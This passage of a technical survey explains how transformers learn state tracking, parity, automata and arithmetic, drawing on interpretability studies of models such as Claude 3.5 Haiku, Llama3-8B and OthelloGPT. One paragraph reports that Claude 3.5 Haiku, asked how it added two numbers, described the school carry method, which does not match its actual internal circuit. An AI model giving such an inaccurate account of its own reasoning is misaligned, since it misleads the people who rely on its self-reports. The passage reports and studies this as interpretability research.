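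Training also often went wrong. In repeated runs on parity and on five objects, accuracy varied widely, and it sometimes fell temporarily or decayed as training continued. Training can therefore reach the 99% figure, but a single run may not.

The networks also had a lot of help in training, where they saw the correct state after every input. Liu and colleagues tried two harder versions. In one, the networks saw only part of each state, such as the position of one of the five objects. The best runs still reached at least 99.6% accuracy on all five machines tested. In the other, they left out states at random. As they left out more states, transformers could fail to learn the five-object task, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed accurate.

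### Depth and width in practice

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much depth transformers need in training as sequences get longer. Their task used A₅, the 60 even shuffles of five cups, and they trained each network on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. One series of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each design, they took the best run and recorded the furthest position n at which it was still correct at least 95% of the time.

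Straight lines fit both series well:

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7

According to these lines, 6 layers can handle about 23 shuffles, 12 layers about 55, and 24 layers about 313. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network adds only about seven shuffles. To reach 100 shuffles, a network of width 512 would need about 16 layers, while a 6-layer network would need a width of about 840,000. That width is far outside the range of the experiment, but it shows how poorly width substitutes for depth on this task.

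Merrill and Sabharwal compare the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling with the 4 in their construction and conclude that the trained networks use layers slightly less efficiently. But the trained networks used fewer layers in total. With 24 layers, they handled about 313 inputs, while the construction is guaranteed to handle only 16. These results are consistent because the construction has to be right on every sequence, while the trained networks only had to be right 95% of the time. The data also cover fewer than four doublings of length, too few to show that depth keeps growing logarithmically.

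### How patching and probing identify a method

Li and colleagues examined the insides of models they had trained to track three or five objects, because high accuracy doesn't show how a network gets its answers. They generated a million different sequences of 100 shuffles and used 90% for training and the rest for analysis. Most of the models came from Pythia and GPT-2, two openly available language model families.

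They considered four methods the models might use:

- tracking the order one shuffle at a time, with one more state in each layer;
- a fully parallel method that takes the same number of layers for any length;
- an associative scan;
- working out whether the final order is an odd or even rearrangement, then using a scan for the rest.

Each method should leave its own pattern in two kinds of test.

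The first test is activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal vectors and measures how the answer changes. Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changes the final order. They ran the model on the altered sequence, but in one layer they replaced the vectors at the first few positions with vectors copied from the original run. If this restores the original answer, the copied vectors carried the information the model needed about the first shuffle.

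To measure the effect, let D be the log-probability of the original answer minus the log-probability of the altered one. The restored share is then

(D with patching − D on the altered sequence) / (D on the original sequence − D on the altered sequence).

A value of 1 means that patching fully restored the original answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

If a transformer ran the earlier scan on eight shuffles, patching position 1 would be enough before the first round, because only that position contains the first shuffle. After one round, the final answer would depend on the block at position 2, which combines shuffles 1 and 2. After two rounds it would depend on position 4, and after three rounds on position 8. The number of positions that need patching would double with each round. With the step-by-step method, that number would grow by only one per layer. With a fully parallel method,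 patching the start would work until the layer that gathers all the inputs, after which only the final position would matter.

The second test is probing, in which the researchers train a linear classifier to read the final order from a layer's vector at the last position. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it, so patching is also necessary. In a scan over sequences of up to 100 shuffles, the share of final orders that a probe can read should roughly double with each layer, from about 8% after three layers to 64% after six, while the step-by-step method would reach only 6% after six. A second probe tests whether the layer contains the parity of the final order, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce.

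### A scan, or parity and then a scan

Li and colleagues found that the trained models fell into two groups, one matching the scan and the other matching parity followed by a scan. Both groups appeared with three objects and with five, and two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different groups. The two tests agreed on which models belonged to which group. No model showed the pattern of the step-by-step method or the fully parallel one.

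The step-by-step method was predictably missing, since 100 shuffles would take about 100 layers. The absence of a fully parallel method for three objects is more surprising, because Liu and colleagues' construction needs only four layers. It uses one counter to track the flips and another to add up the signed rotations. The parity-first models learned something like the flip counter, but then used a scan instead of a second counter. So even when a constant-depth shortcut exists, models may learn a shortcut that needs more rounds for longer sequences.

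Attention patterns and probes also support the division into two groups. Parity-first models had attention heads that concentrated on odd shuffles, as counting them requires. In one three-object parity-first model, a head gave significantly more attention to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure for any head in a comparable scan model was 3%. At around the second layer, probes on the three-object parity-first models gave the correct order a probability of about one third. This is the probability expected from parity alone, because three of the six possible orders are odd and three are even.

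The scan models had no such heads. Their strongest attention links formed a tree, with each successive layer connecting positions further apart. The tree had redundant and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect that it was several overlapping trees.

They also caution that a model using a method must show that method's pattern, but a model can show the pattern without using the method. For example, it could gather information over distances similar to a scan's but combine it differently. The tests therefore rule out two methods more firmly than they establish the other two. The second stage of the parity-first method is particularly unclear. In a five-object model, the vectors formed four clusters according to the place of one object, but the researchers did not work out how the model computed the rest of the order.

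Liu and colleagues found similar partial evidence for the walk between two walls. In a trained network, one head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, as it would to add up moves. Heads in the fourth layer picked out the last visits to the left and right walls. These are the main components of the two-layer construction, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that the whole network follows it.

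### What pretraining changes

Whether a model learned a scan or learned parity first depended much more on its type and starting weights than on its size. Li and colleagues found that Pythia models usually learned a scan if they had already trained on ordinary text, and parity first if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods in both cases.

To find out which part of pretraining made the difference, the researchers created artificial documents whose only "words" were the six shuffles of three objects. Each document mixed several topics, and each topic favoured certain shuffles. Models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn a scan. Documents of completely random shuffles had no such effect, so practice at predicting the next word was not enough without some statistical structure in the text.

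Training models first to report only whether the final order was odd or even led them to learn the parity-first method instead. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have learned a scan. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them made no clear difference to which method models learned. In five such runs with GPT-2, two models learned a scan and three learned the parity-first method.

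Parity-first models learned the parity for all 100 positions before they could give the full order at most of them. Scan models learned both together, first on short sequences and then on longer ones, and tended to reach a lower error sooner. An early parity rule can therefore be a useful heuristic but still lead to a worse final solution.

All these models were trained directly on shuffles. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models might use similar methods for code, games or stories. Their reason is that fine-tuning sometimes reuses mechanisms a model already has.

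### Counts that training never covered

Shortcuts can fail when test sequences differ from those in training, and parity is the clearest case. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then tested them on sequences with different shares of 1s. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half. The researchers sorted the test sequences by their number of 1s and found that the errors occurred at counts that were rare or absent in training.

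This happens because a network that counts has to learn separately whether each count is odd, and random training sequences almost never contain very high or very low counts. The LSTMs in the experiment, which can carry just the state forward, stayed at 100% accuracy whatever the share of 1s.

Longer sequences cause the same failure. A random sequence of 200 bits contains 100 ones on average, a count that would occur in 100-bit training sequences only if every bit were a 1. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond the training length on both parity and bracket matching. Unfamiliar position codes were part of the cause. Shifting the positions at random during training, so that training covered all the codes used in testing, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Removing the codes did not make it perfect either.

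A scan doesn't rely on a count that could grow beyond the range seen in training, but it needs an extra round whenever the length doubles. The longest look-back is 64 places for 100 inputs and 128 for 200, and training on shorter sequences would not teach a layer to look back that far. This fits what Li and colleagues observed in both groups of models, which were almost perfect up to about the training length and then lost accuracy over a short range of lengths. The scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first models did. In the parity-first models, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did.

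Liu and colleagues found a way to keep accuracy perfect on longer sequences for parity and brackets. They trained transformers to write out intermediate states and added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. The written states turned the task back into a series of short steps, so the network no longer used a shortcut.

Transformers fail on the flip-flop for another reason. The network does not need to count, but it has to find the last input that set the bit, however many inputs have left the bit unchanged since. In the construction, the attention weights must grow with the length of the sequence to keep older inputs from interfering with the answer, but a trained network's weights are fixed. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), by the same five researchers as *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studies such errors. Yang,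 Veseli and colleagues cite it in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) as evidence that transformers do not reliably generalize to longer sequences on this task. They also point out that the task is hard because some inputs leave the bit unchanged; without those, the last input alone would give the answer.

### Which machines extend to longer inputs

Yang and colleagues asked exactly which regular languages transformers can learn on short strings and then handle on longer ones. A regular language is the set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. Their answer relies on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier positions that meet a condition, compare the counts, and use the results in further counts. A C-RASP program can check whether a string contains more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is odd.

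Earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that, under certain theoretical assumptions, transformers are guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs on problems that C-RASP can express. No one has proved that they must fail on other problems, but experiments suggest that they do. Yang and colleagues prove which regular languages C-RASP contains, all of which can be built by combining automata that match brackets up to a fixed nesting depth. They also give an algorithm that decides whether a language belongs to the class, in time polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on its automaton.

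Two of the paper's examples are languages that look almost the same. One contains all strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other contains all strings made from ab and aabb. Transformers generalize to longer strings far better on one than on the other.

Suppose a network keeps a running total of a's minus b's. In the language with aabb, the total is 1 after "a" and also after "aab". Either letter may follow "a", but only b may follow "aab", so the network has to distinguish the two prefixes. In the language with bbaa, the total is −1 after "b" and also after "bba", which creates the same difficulty.

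For bbaa, the network solves the problem with a second count, the number of b's minus the number of a's that arrived when the total was −1. This count is 0 after "b" and 1 after "bba", no matter how many blocks came before, because each complete block returns it to 0. For aabb, the corresponding count of a's minus b's that arrived at a total of 1 falls by one with each ab block, so after many blocks it is little help in tracking the current one. The network would instead need a flip-flop, a memory of how the current block began that each new block overwrites.

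The paper's algorithm looks for bounded counts like the one for bbaa and keeps adding counts that separate more of the automaton's states. If it runs out of such counts before it has separated enough states, the language is not in C-RASP.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 125 regular languages to give the automaton's state after each symbol. The training strings had up to 50 symbols and the test strings up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, the networks stayed close to perfect well beyond the training length. On the others, accuracy fell quickly, usually soon after 50 symbols. The same pattern appeared with ten times as much training data, and in a second set of 50 languages that were more complex and had training strings of up to 200 symbols.

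For each language, the researchers chose the design that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starts to get five networks that were perfect at the training lengths. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing because even the best designs did not overcome them, but the successes are weaker evidence of how an ordinary training run would turn out.

Yang and colleagues also removed position codes from the networks to match the theory, and they note that networks with position codes would need a different characterization. They inserted a separator after every symbol so that a network could not find the state just by reading the latest symbol at the same position. The result describes well what such transformers learn about state tracking in general, but a standard model may easily learn some languages outside the class by using cues that the experiment removed.

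C-RASP cannot express parity or the flip-flop, although the constant-depth constructions are built from them. It also cannot express the five cups or any other reversible machine in which an input changes the state, because it cannot count in a cycle. The walk between two walls is outside C-RASP too, because it contains a flip-flop. Enough left moves always bring the walker to one wall, and enough right moves bring it to the other. A machine can therefore have a constant-depth solution at every length even though transformers trained on short sequences fail on longer ones.

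The two results are compatible because the constant-depth theorem allows a different network for each length, while a trained network uses the same weights for all lengths. So although the theorem shows how little depth these tasks require, a network trained on sequences of 50 inputs may not have learned a rule that works on sequences of 500.

### How much data each length needs

Training on every length that will come up in use could avoid the problem of longer sequences. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data this takes. Their main task was addition modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. They searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, and repeated the search for different lengths, moduli and types of network, using more than 200,000 training runs in total.

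The table gives the number of training sequences needed for parity, with lengths spread evenly from 2 to the maximum. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one.

| Network and training signal | Up to 5 inputs | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, state after each input | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, state after each input | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformer, final state only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
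| LSTM, final state only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |

When training gives the state after each input, the LSTM gets 30 examples of the same simple rule from one 30-bit sequence, so it needs fewer sequences as they get longer, whereas the transformer needs more. When training gives only the final state, the transformer needs 549 examples for lengths up to 10, more than a quarter of the full lookup table of 2,044 sequences.

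Larger state spaces widen the gap. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 inputs, the transformer needed about 2 million sequences to learn to output the running total after each input, all in one forward pass. When it could read the whole input first and then write out the running totals one by one, it needed only 1,700.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether what a network learns at one length helps at another. They define a sharing factor,

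κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N_n is the number of sequences needed to train a separate network for length n, and N_joint is the number needed to train one network for all lengths up to L. If lessons carry over between lengths, joint training is cheaper and κ is above 1. If the network learns each length separately, κ is about 1. A value below 1 means that training on one length interferes with training on another.

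For addition modulo 5 with up to 10 inputs, transformers had a sharing factor of about 1 or less under every kind of training. With written steps, the factor was 0.28, so a single network for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate networks combined. Recurrent networks had factors far above 1, except when they had to write the running totals after reading the whole input. The networks with high sharing factors were also the ones that worked on sequences longer than any in training.

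Written steps are not enough to produce a general method. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers learned from few examples with written steps but did not generalize to longer sequences, whereas Liu and colleagues' did when they also had a bias towards recent positions. The network still has to find the right earlier result and the right input for each step, and it can learn a way of finding them that works only at particular lengths.

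The sharing factor measures how much data a transformer needs to learn, not what mechanism it learns, so it does not prove that the transformer contains a separate circuit for each length. A clean scan would use almost the same operations on sequences of 9 and 10 inputs, so one would expect some sharing between them. These small networks may have learned something less regular than the models that Li and colleagues examined. The small networks also started from random weights and trained on artificial tasks, and a large pretrained model could need much less data.

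### Adding recurrence

Another remedy is to change the architecture so that it can carry a state from one input to the next. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits a transformer's layers into two groups. The lower group, the encoder, processes all the known tokens in parallel. The upper group, the decoder, processes them in order, and at each token it receives the encoder's output and its own final output from the previous token.

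This makes the serial depth grow with the input length. With four encoder and four decoder layers, the longest path through a sequence of 256 inputs can be 4 + 256 × 4 = 1,028 layers, compared with eight in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. The looped network still applies only eight layers to each token.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight-layer versions on parity with up to 40 bits. On 256 bits, two of the designs were right every time in all three runs, while an ordinary transformer scored 50%, the same as guessing. They also trained models on sequences of 32 moves of five objects, where each move either swapped two objects or did nothing. On sequences of 256 moves, the version with four decoder layers gave the correct final order 97% of the time. The ordinary transformer was correct 0.85% of the time, about the same as picking one of the 120 possible orders at random.

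The improvement depended on feeding the decoder's output back. Without this loop, accuracy on both tasks was close to chance from 64 inputs onward. For the five objects, accuracy at 256 moves was close to chance with one decoder layer and rose with each additional layer up to four. At 512 moves, even the best design's average accuracy fell to 56%, with large differences between runs.

The five-object result applies only to single swaps. When each move could be any of the 120 shuffles, as in the standard task, all the networks stayed close to chance. In principle, a recurrent decoder needs to learn only one step, combining the current order with the next shuffle, but there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 such combinations, compared with 120 × 11 = 1,320 for the swaps. The networks also trained on only about a million sequences, a hundredth of what Merrill and Sabharwal used. The failure may therefore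 be due more to limited training than to the architecture, but the experiment does not show that the looped design solves the standard task.

The loop also slows training, as in other recurrent networks. Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the decoder processes four tokens at a time and passes its output on only after each group. In a timing test, this made training steps 2.3 times as fast. Accuracy on 64-bit parity stayed at 99%, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20% with four decoder layers. With three, it was 50%. Two layers are enough to combine four swaps in the idealized scan, so depth alone probably does not explain the drop. Training again failed to find a short parallel solution that should exist in theory.

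## Lookup tables and heuristics inside language models

Most of the networks above were trained on one artificial task. General-purpose language models learn skills such as arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers examining them have mostly found collections of partial rules instead of a clean scan or counter. Each rule narrows down the answer. Because no rule depends on another's result, the rules can run in parallel and require few layers.

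The school method for adding 36 and 59 adds the last digits to get 15, then carries the 1 before adding the tens. Two partial rules can together find the sum without first computing the carry. One estimates the sum, say at about 92. The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95.

Neither rule is enough alone, because the estimate is off by 3 and 18 possible sums of two-digit numbers end in 5. Together, they always give the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5.

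This also saves storage. Suppose a network rounds both numbers to the nearest multiple of 5. Each is then off by at most 2, so the estimated sum is off by at most 4. For numbers from 0 to 99, a table of rounded sums needs 21 × 21 = 441 entries and a table of last digits needs 100. Together, these two incomplete tables give every sum exactly with 541 entries, instead of the 10,000 in a full table.

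### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found these two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons in such models often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers built a replacement model with 30 million "features", artificial neurons that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They also plotted each addition feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what it responds to.

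For 36 + 59, one path contained a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. The other contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combined to give 95.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the table and has not simply memorized each answer.

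The model can also use the result of a lookup in a further calculation. It correctly completes the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the answer 9, but they also activated features that use 9 as an intermediate result when a multiplication follows. The rules for a single sum can run in parallel, but the multiplication still has to come after the addition.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method, including the carry. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this description doesn't match the model's actual method because models learn to explain addition from explanations in their training text, while the circuits that do the addition develop separately during training.

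The replacement model only approximates the original. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain how the original model selects which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The swap experiment is stronger evidence than the traced paths because it changed the output of the original model.

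### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found many more kinds of rule in four openly available models, including Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the later layers computed the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic performance.

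The researchers checked which inputs activated each neuron and which answers it made more likely. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to one of the inputs being in a certain range, to a remainder, or to a pattern of digits. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

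A made-up example shows how several rules together could produce the answer 158. A rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for even results cuts these to 16, and a rule for results with a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 leaves only 158, 168 and 178. A second range rule, for results from 140 to 160, then leaves 158. In the real models, each rule only adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

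They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29% on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt had a much larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This was true throughout the part of training they studied, so the heuristics did not replace some earlier method.

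Llama3-8B's mistakes did not seem to come from a lack of rules. On average, the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The comparison covered only 50 prompts of each kind, and the difference was small.

The classification describes individual neurons better than it describes how they work together. We would expect to find one neuron for a range of results and another for a remainder whether the model used a loose vote or the exact method with 541 table entries. To distinguish the two, we have to know whether the rules always rank the right answer first. In Llama3-8B they did not, since the model made errors.

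Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, confirmed much of this in three Llama-3 models and tested whether the same neurons work when a calculation is written as plain arithmetic, a word problem or Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. For multiplications with an answer below 1,000, Llama-3-8B got 97% right in code but only 65% in word problems.

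Even so, a small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. The researchers took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Using the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

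Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. However, the copied activity came from later layers of a run with the same numbers, so it may already have contained the answer. The experiment shows that both formats share a route to the output but is weaker evidence that they share the whole calculation. The rules also matched only roughly, with 31% of the shared neurons falling into exactly the same categories in all three formats.

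Researchers have proposed several other accounts of how language models do arithmetic, including one in which models represent numbers as points on circles or spirals. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified explanation.

### Carries and near misses

Llama-3 models read numbers up to 999 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may work differently. Carries are a more direct problem for digit-by-digit models, which usually write a sum from left to right and so need the carry into each column before they have written the columns to its right.

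When two numbers are added, the carry, which moves from right to left, is a flip-flop, the one-bit memory from earlier sections. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, one that adds up to 8 or less sets it to 0, and one that adds up to 9 leaves it unchanged. The exact shortcut is to find the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9. A heuristic could check only the nearest three columns to the right, which would determine the carry in 999 out of 1,000 random cases.

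Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something less discrete in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that reads digits separately. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. From the model's last layer, they could read both the sum of the current column and an estimate of what would flow in from the right. They define this second quantity as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …,

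where r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the two columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer starts with 6.

A slightly inaccurate estimate of Φ still gives the right carry when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 1.99 it can turn a carry of 1 into 2. The model's off-by-one errors clustered near whole numbers, as this account predicts. Wen and colleagues fitted the error rates by assuming random noise in the estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. That implies an error rate of roughly 42% when Φ is 0.01 from a whole number, 16% at 0.05, and almost zero halfway between whole numbers.

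They also corrected the model's output by recombining the column sum and carry that they read from the model, which got 86.7% of digits right. The carry was the main source of error, since substituting its true value raised accuracy to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

A bag of unrelated heuristics does not easily explain these results. The column sum plus the carry is the right formula for every input, and the model seems to compute both parts, but one too imprecisely. Wen and colleagues used probes to read these quantities but did not trace the circuit that produces them, so the model could still be estimating the carry with many smaller rules.

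### Rules for a board game

Othello is a harder test of whether partial rules can replace many steps. Players place discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Which discs change depends on the board before the move, so following a game of up to 60 moves seems to take one step per move. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves, has eight layers.

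OthelloGPT predicts legal moves with more than 99% accuracy, and linear probes can read the board from its middle layers. A table of known games cannot explain this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that performance stayed high when Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built OthelloGPT, removed large parts of the tree of possible games from the training data.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in individual neurons by trying to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square was empty. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes one move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs that the move would trap.

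The researchers then disabled the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The rules therefore matter for the cases they describe, but in most of those cases the probability did not fall that far, which suggests that the network has other ways of recognizing that the move is legal. The remaining neurons may also take part in calculations that no short rule describes.

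OthelloGPT's errors increase as games get longer. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability OthelloGPT gave to illegal moves, measured over 1,000 games, rose to 7.1% by move 58.

Cao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues that found a larger weakness. A version trained on championship games did not treat identical boards as the same state, so it could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on random legal games did not have this problem. Strong players make only a narrow range of moves, so a network can do well on their games with rules that fail elsewhere.

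### Chains of equations

In multi-step arithmetic, the training data can determine whether a network learns a general method. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* describes experiments with a 12-layer GPT-2 that had to solve chains such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b" without writing intermediate results. The arithmetic was modulo 23, and the training problems had up to five steps.

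When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network solved every new problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching showed each intermediate result moving to a later position and a higher layer. When the researchers limited attention to the current equation, so that no result could pass to the next one, the network could no longer solve the problems. The network worked through the steps in sequence, and its 12 layers were enough for seven steps, so this is not a shortcut in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

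The experiment also bears on the argument in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching pieces of calculations in their training data. The low scores it reported on tasks such as multiplying long numbers came from GPT-4 and earlier models. Later models have done much better, but the proposed mechanism could still be right.

The equation experiment controlled for one form of memorization. If a training problem contained "f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f", no test problem could start with the same two calculations, even with different variable names. The network therefore could not recall the result of those two steps from training, but it still solved all the problems of up to five steps. Training had included every possible single step, so the network was combining known steps in new ways, as does any step-by-step method that stores its basic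 operations in a table.

When the researchers shuffled the equations in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, whatever the order of the equations in the test. The errors depended on how many equations subtracted a variable, as "b = 3 − a" does. The table gives the accuracy for test problems whose equations appear in the order of calculation.

| Length of problem | No subtracted variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
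|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

With 23 possible answers, guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The pattern suggests that the network added up all the numbers using the signs in front of them. This gives the right answer for the first example, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The rule fails if the second equation is "b = 3 − a", because the 6 and the 2 then have to change sign. Each later equation has a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable, so about a third of five-step problems contain no such subtraction. A network can therefore get a good part of the available accuracy from this rule.

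Training found a heuristic even though an exact shallow solution should exist, so too little depth does not explain the failure. Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything before it, much as flipping the triangle reversed its rotations. The same kind of solution therefore works here. The model can count the reversals, give each number its sign, and add. This takes a constant number of layers when the equations are in order. Shuffled equations must also be linked, which the doubling method for following links can do in a few rounds.

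Four large language models from 2024 showed a similar weakness on three-step problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on these three-step ones, so the number of steps did not reliably predict difficulty. The researchers did not examine these models' internals, and similar errors can have different causes.

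### Retrieval instead of tracking

A model may also avoid tracking a changing state by retrieving information from the text only when a question makes it relevant. Attention allows this because it can look up any earlier token. Mozer and colleagues distinguish this retrieval from maintaining a state that changes with each input.

One example is a game in which a player guesses a number between 1 and 100 and the model answers "higher" or "lower". The model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, so it doesn't need to have chosen a number. It needs only the highest guess it answered with "higher" and the lowest it answered with "lower". It can look up both in parallel, however many guesses there have been.

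The same holds for some computer programs. If each line sets a variable to a fixed value, as in "x = 5", the current value is in the most recent line that sets x. If lines can copy one variable to another, as in "x = y", the model has to follow a chain of copies, and the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. A line such as "x = x + 3" requires a running sum. If the lines rearrange five variables in arbitrary ways, the problem is as hard as tracking the five cups, because the current arrangement doesn't appear anywhere in the text.

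A state-tracking test may mainly measure retrieval. If most questions are about variables that were recently set to a fixed value, a high score is weak evidence that a model can combine a long series of changes. Text that periodically restates the situation also makes the task easier, because the model can work from the latest restatement.

Models can also fail when retrieval would be enough. In a number-guessing game described by Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 (Fast) answered "lower" to guesses of 60 and 41, then "higher" to a guess of 70. A version that could write hidden notes chose 42 as its number, then answered "lower" to a guess of 42. A single comparison with something already in the text would have prevented each mistake, so neither is evidence of too little depth.

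### Average accuracy and worst-case bounds

High accuracy on a test cannot refute the worst-case bounds from earlier sections, which only rule out networks that are right on every input of every length. The bounds also don't apply to most of the tasks in this section. Adding two numbers and solving ordered chains of equations both have exact constant-depth solutions, so success on them is not evidence about whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

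For the same reason, errors on these tasks don't show that a model has run into a depth limit or that it lacks a general method. Qwen3-4B's carry errors are consistent with a correct formula and an imprecise estimate. When a Llama model fails on a word problem but adds the same numbers correctly in code, the error may come from how it parses the problem.

Telling a table, a set of heuristics and an exact shortcut apart takes tests on which they would give different results:

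| Test | Lookup table | Set of heuristics | Exact shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave some inputs out of training | fails on those inputs | mostly works if the rules still cover them | works if training still taught the full method |
| Choose inputs on which likely rules conflict | no special difficulty if they are in the table | errors cluster there | no errors, apart from limited precision |
| Disable one component | a few stored answers change | accuracy falls where one rule applies | every answer that needs that step suffers |
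| Replace an intermediate value | there may be none to replace | the answer shifts, but other rules may resist | the answer changes exactly as the method predicts |

A model can use several methods at once, so no single row of the table is decisive. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another went more directly from Dallas to Austin. Replacing Texas with California in the first path changed the answer to Sacramento, so the two-step path influenced the output, though it was not the only one.

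For small problems, researchers can also check every input. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so testing them all would establish whether a model's rules, taken together, are exact for those sums. It would not show whether the same method works for longer numbers. A test of longer numbers has to include cases that a rule based only on nearby digits would get wrong, such as 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555. Every column except the last adds up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. A carry has to travel that far in only about one in a billion sums of random ten-digit numbers.

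## How much models solve without writing steps

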